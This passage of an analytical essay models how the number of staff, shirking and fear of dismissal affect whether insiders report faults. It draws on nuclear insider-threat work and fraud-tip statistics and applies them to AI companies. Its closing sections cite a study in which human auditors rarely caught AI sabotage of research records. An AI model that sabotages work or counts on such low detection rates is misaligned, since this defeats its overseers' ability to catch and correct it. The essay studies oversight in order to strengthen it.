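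Each member of the ruler's staff starts with a much lower chance of catching a fault, so even mild shirking could matter. Suppose each added person makes everyone shirk slightly more, which reduces each person's chance of catching the fault by 1% of its current level. Fifty people then miss the fault 21% of the time, compared with 7.7% without shirking. A group of about 100 does best, missing it 15% of the time. If the reduction is 5%, the best group has 20 people and misses the fault 68% of the time. Fifty people then miss it 82% of the time and ten people 73%, so a ruler who cut his staff from 50 to 10 would have fewer leaks and fewer missed faults.

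Shirking that strong would overturn the argument that a smaller circle misses more warnings. It seems unlikely among engineers who each check their own part of a system, but quite possible among 50 officials who all receive the same daily summary. OpenAI's responders in June may have assumed that another team was dealing with the message board, although the company did not say so in its account.

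Having more colleagues can also make people braver. Bunn cites guards at American plants who said they would probably run from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outnumbered, and argues that they would be more likely to fight if there were more of them. Similarly, an analyst may be more willing to tell a ruler that his system is wrong if three colleagues have seen the same problem. A plant with more people can also require two of them to be present for any dangerous task.

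Bunn found no public data on how strong any of these effects were. Sagan recalled, in a talk published by his Stanford research centre, CISAC (2017), that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

### What fraud investigators know about tips

There is much better data on how organisations discover fraud, another kind of misbehaviour that people try to hide. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, while internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so roughly a quarter of the frauds were discovered because an employee reported them.

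This supports the view that informed people are hard to replace. Automated monitoring of transactions found no more than 5% of the cases, though it found them sooner, typically after seven months, compared with 12 months for frauds revealed by tips.

About a third of the tips came from customers, suppliers, competitors and other outsiders. A secret security system has no such outsiders, except perhaps the people it wrongly accuses, and a ruler is unlikely to believe them. Organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000, against $150,000 for those without, and discovered the fraud after 11 months rather than 17. Well-run organisations may simply be more likely to have hotlines, but the difference is what we would expect if easier reporting raises s.

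Organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median fraud loss of any size group, $126,000. They also tend to have fewer controls against fraud, so this doesn't show that having fewer people around caused the larger losses.

The survey covers only detected frauds. It can't provide a value for s either, because nobody knows how many employees noticed something and kept quiet. ACFE reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, yet the typical fraud lasted a year. An AI system's misbehaviour may be even harder to recognise, because very few employees know a model's normal output the way most know an honest expense claim.

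### What nobody has measured for AI

No AI company has published an estimate of s for its staff. The closest evidence is the 17% success rate of human auditors who searched records of AI research for sabotage. But the auditors knew what they were looking for and had the whole record. An engineer with other work would probably be less likely to notice a given fault on a given day, though he might have many days to notice it.

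That study also suggests that auditors miss much of the same sabotage. If we treat their average score of 22% as each auditor's chance of success, three auditors who made independent mistakes would together reach about 53%. Combining three to six audits of each record produced only 47%, so some of the sabotage was evidently hard for all of them to detect.

The leak rate among AI staff is also unknown. Newspapers report leaks from AI companies fairly often, but calculating q requires knowing how many people had kept each secret and for how long. Nobody has measured how much less willing the remaining staff are to report a fault after a dismissal, and no records exist from which to estimate M.

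AI auditors could raise s without adding much to the leak risk, though copies of one auditor would share a blind spot.

A developer could measure some of these quantities without spending much. Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already stage, but warned that guards know when a test is on and may shirk less than usual. An AI company could avoid that problem by planting harmless faults in its working systems without telling the staff, then counting how many people noticed and how many reported them. If it did this before and after a round of dismissals, it would have the first real estimate of how fear changes s.

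A head of state could run the same test on his list of plotters by adding a dead officer's name. If nobody mentioned it, he would still not know whether his staff had missed the name or been afraid to point it out, and they would be unlikely to admit to either.
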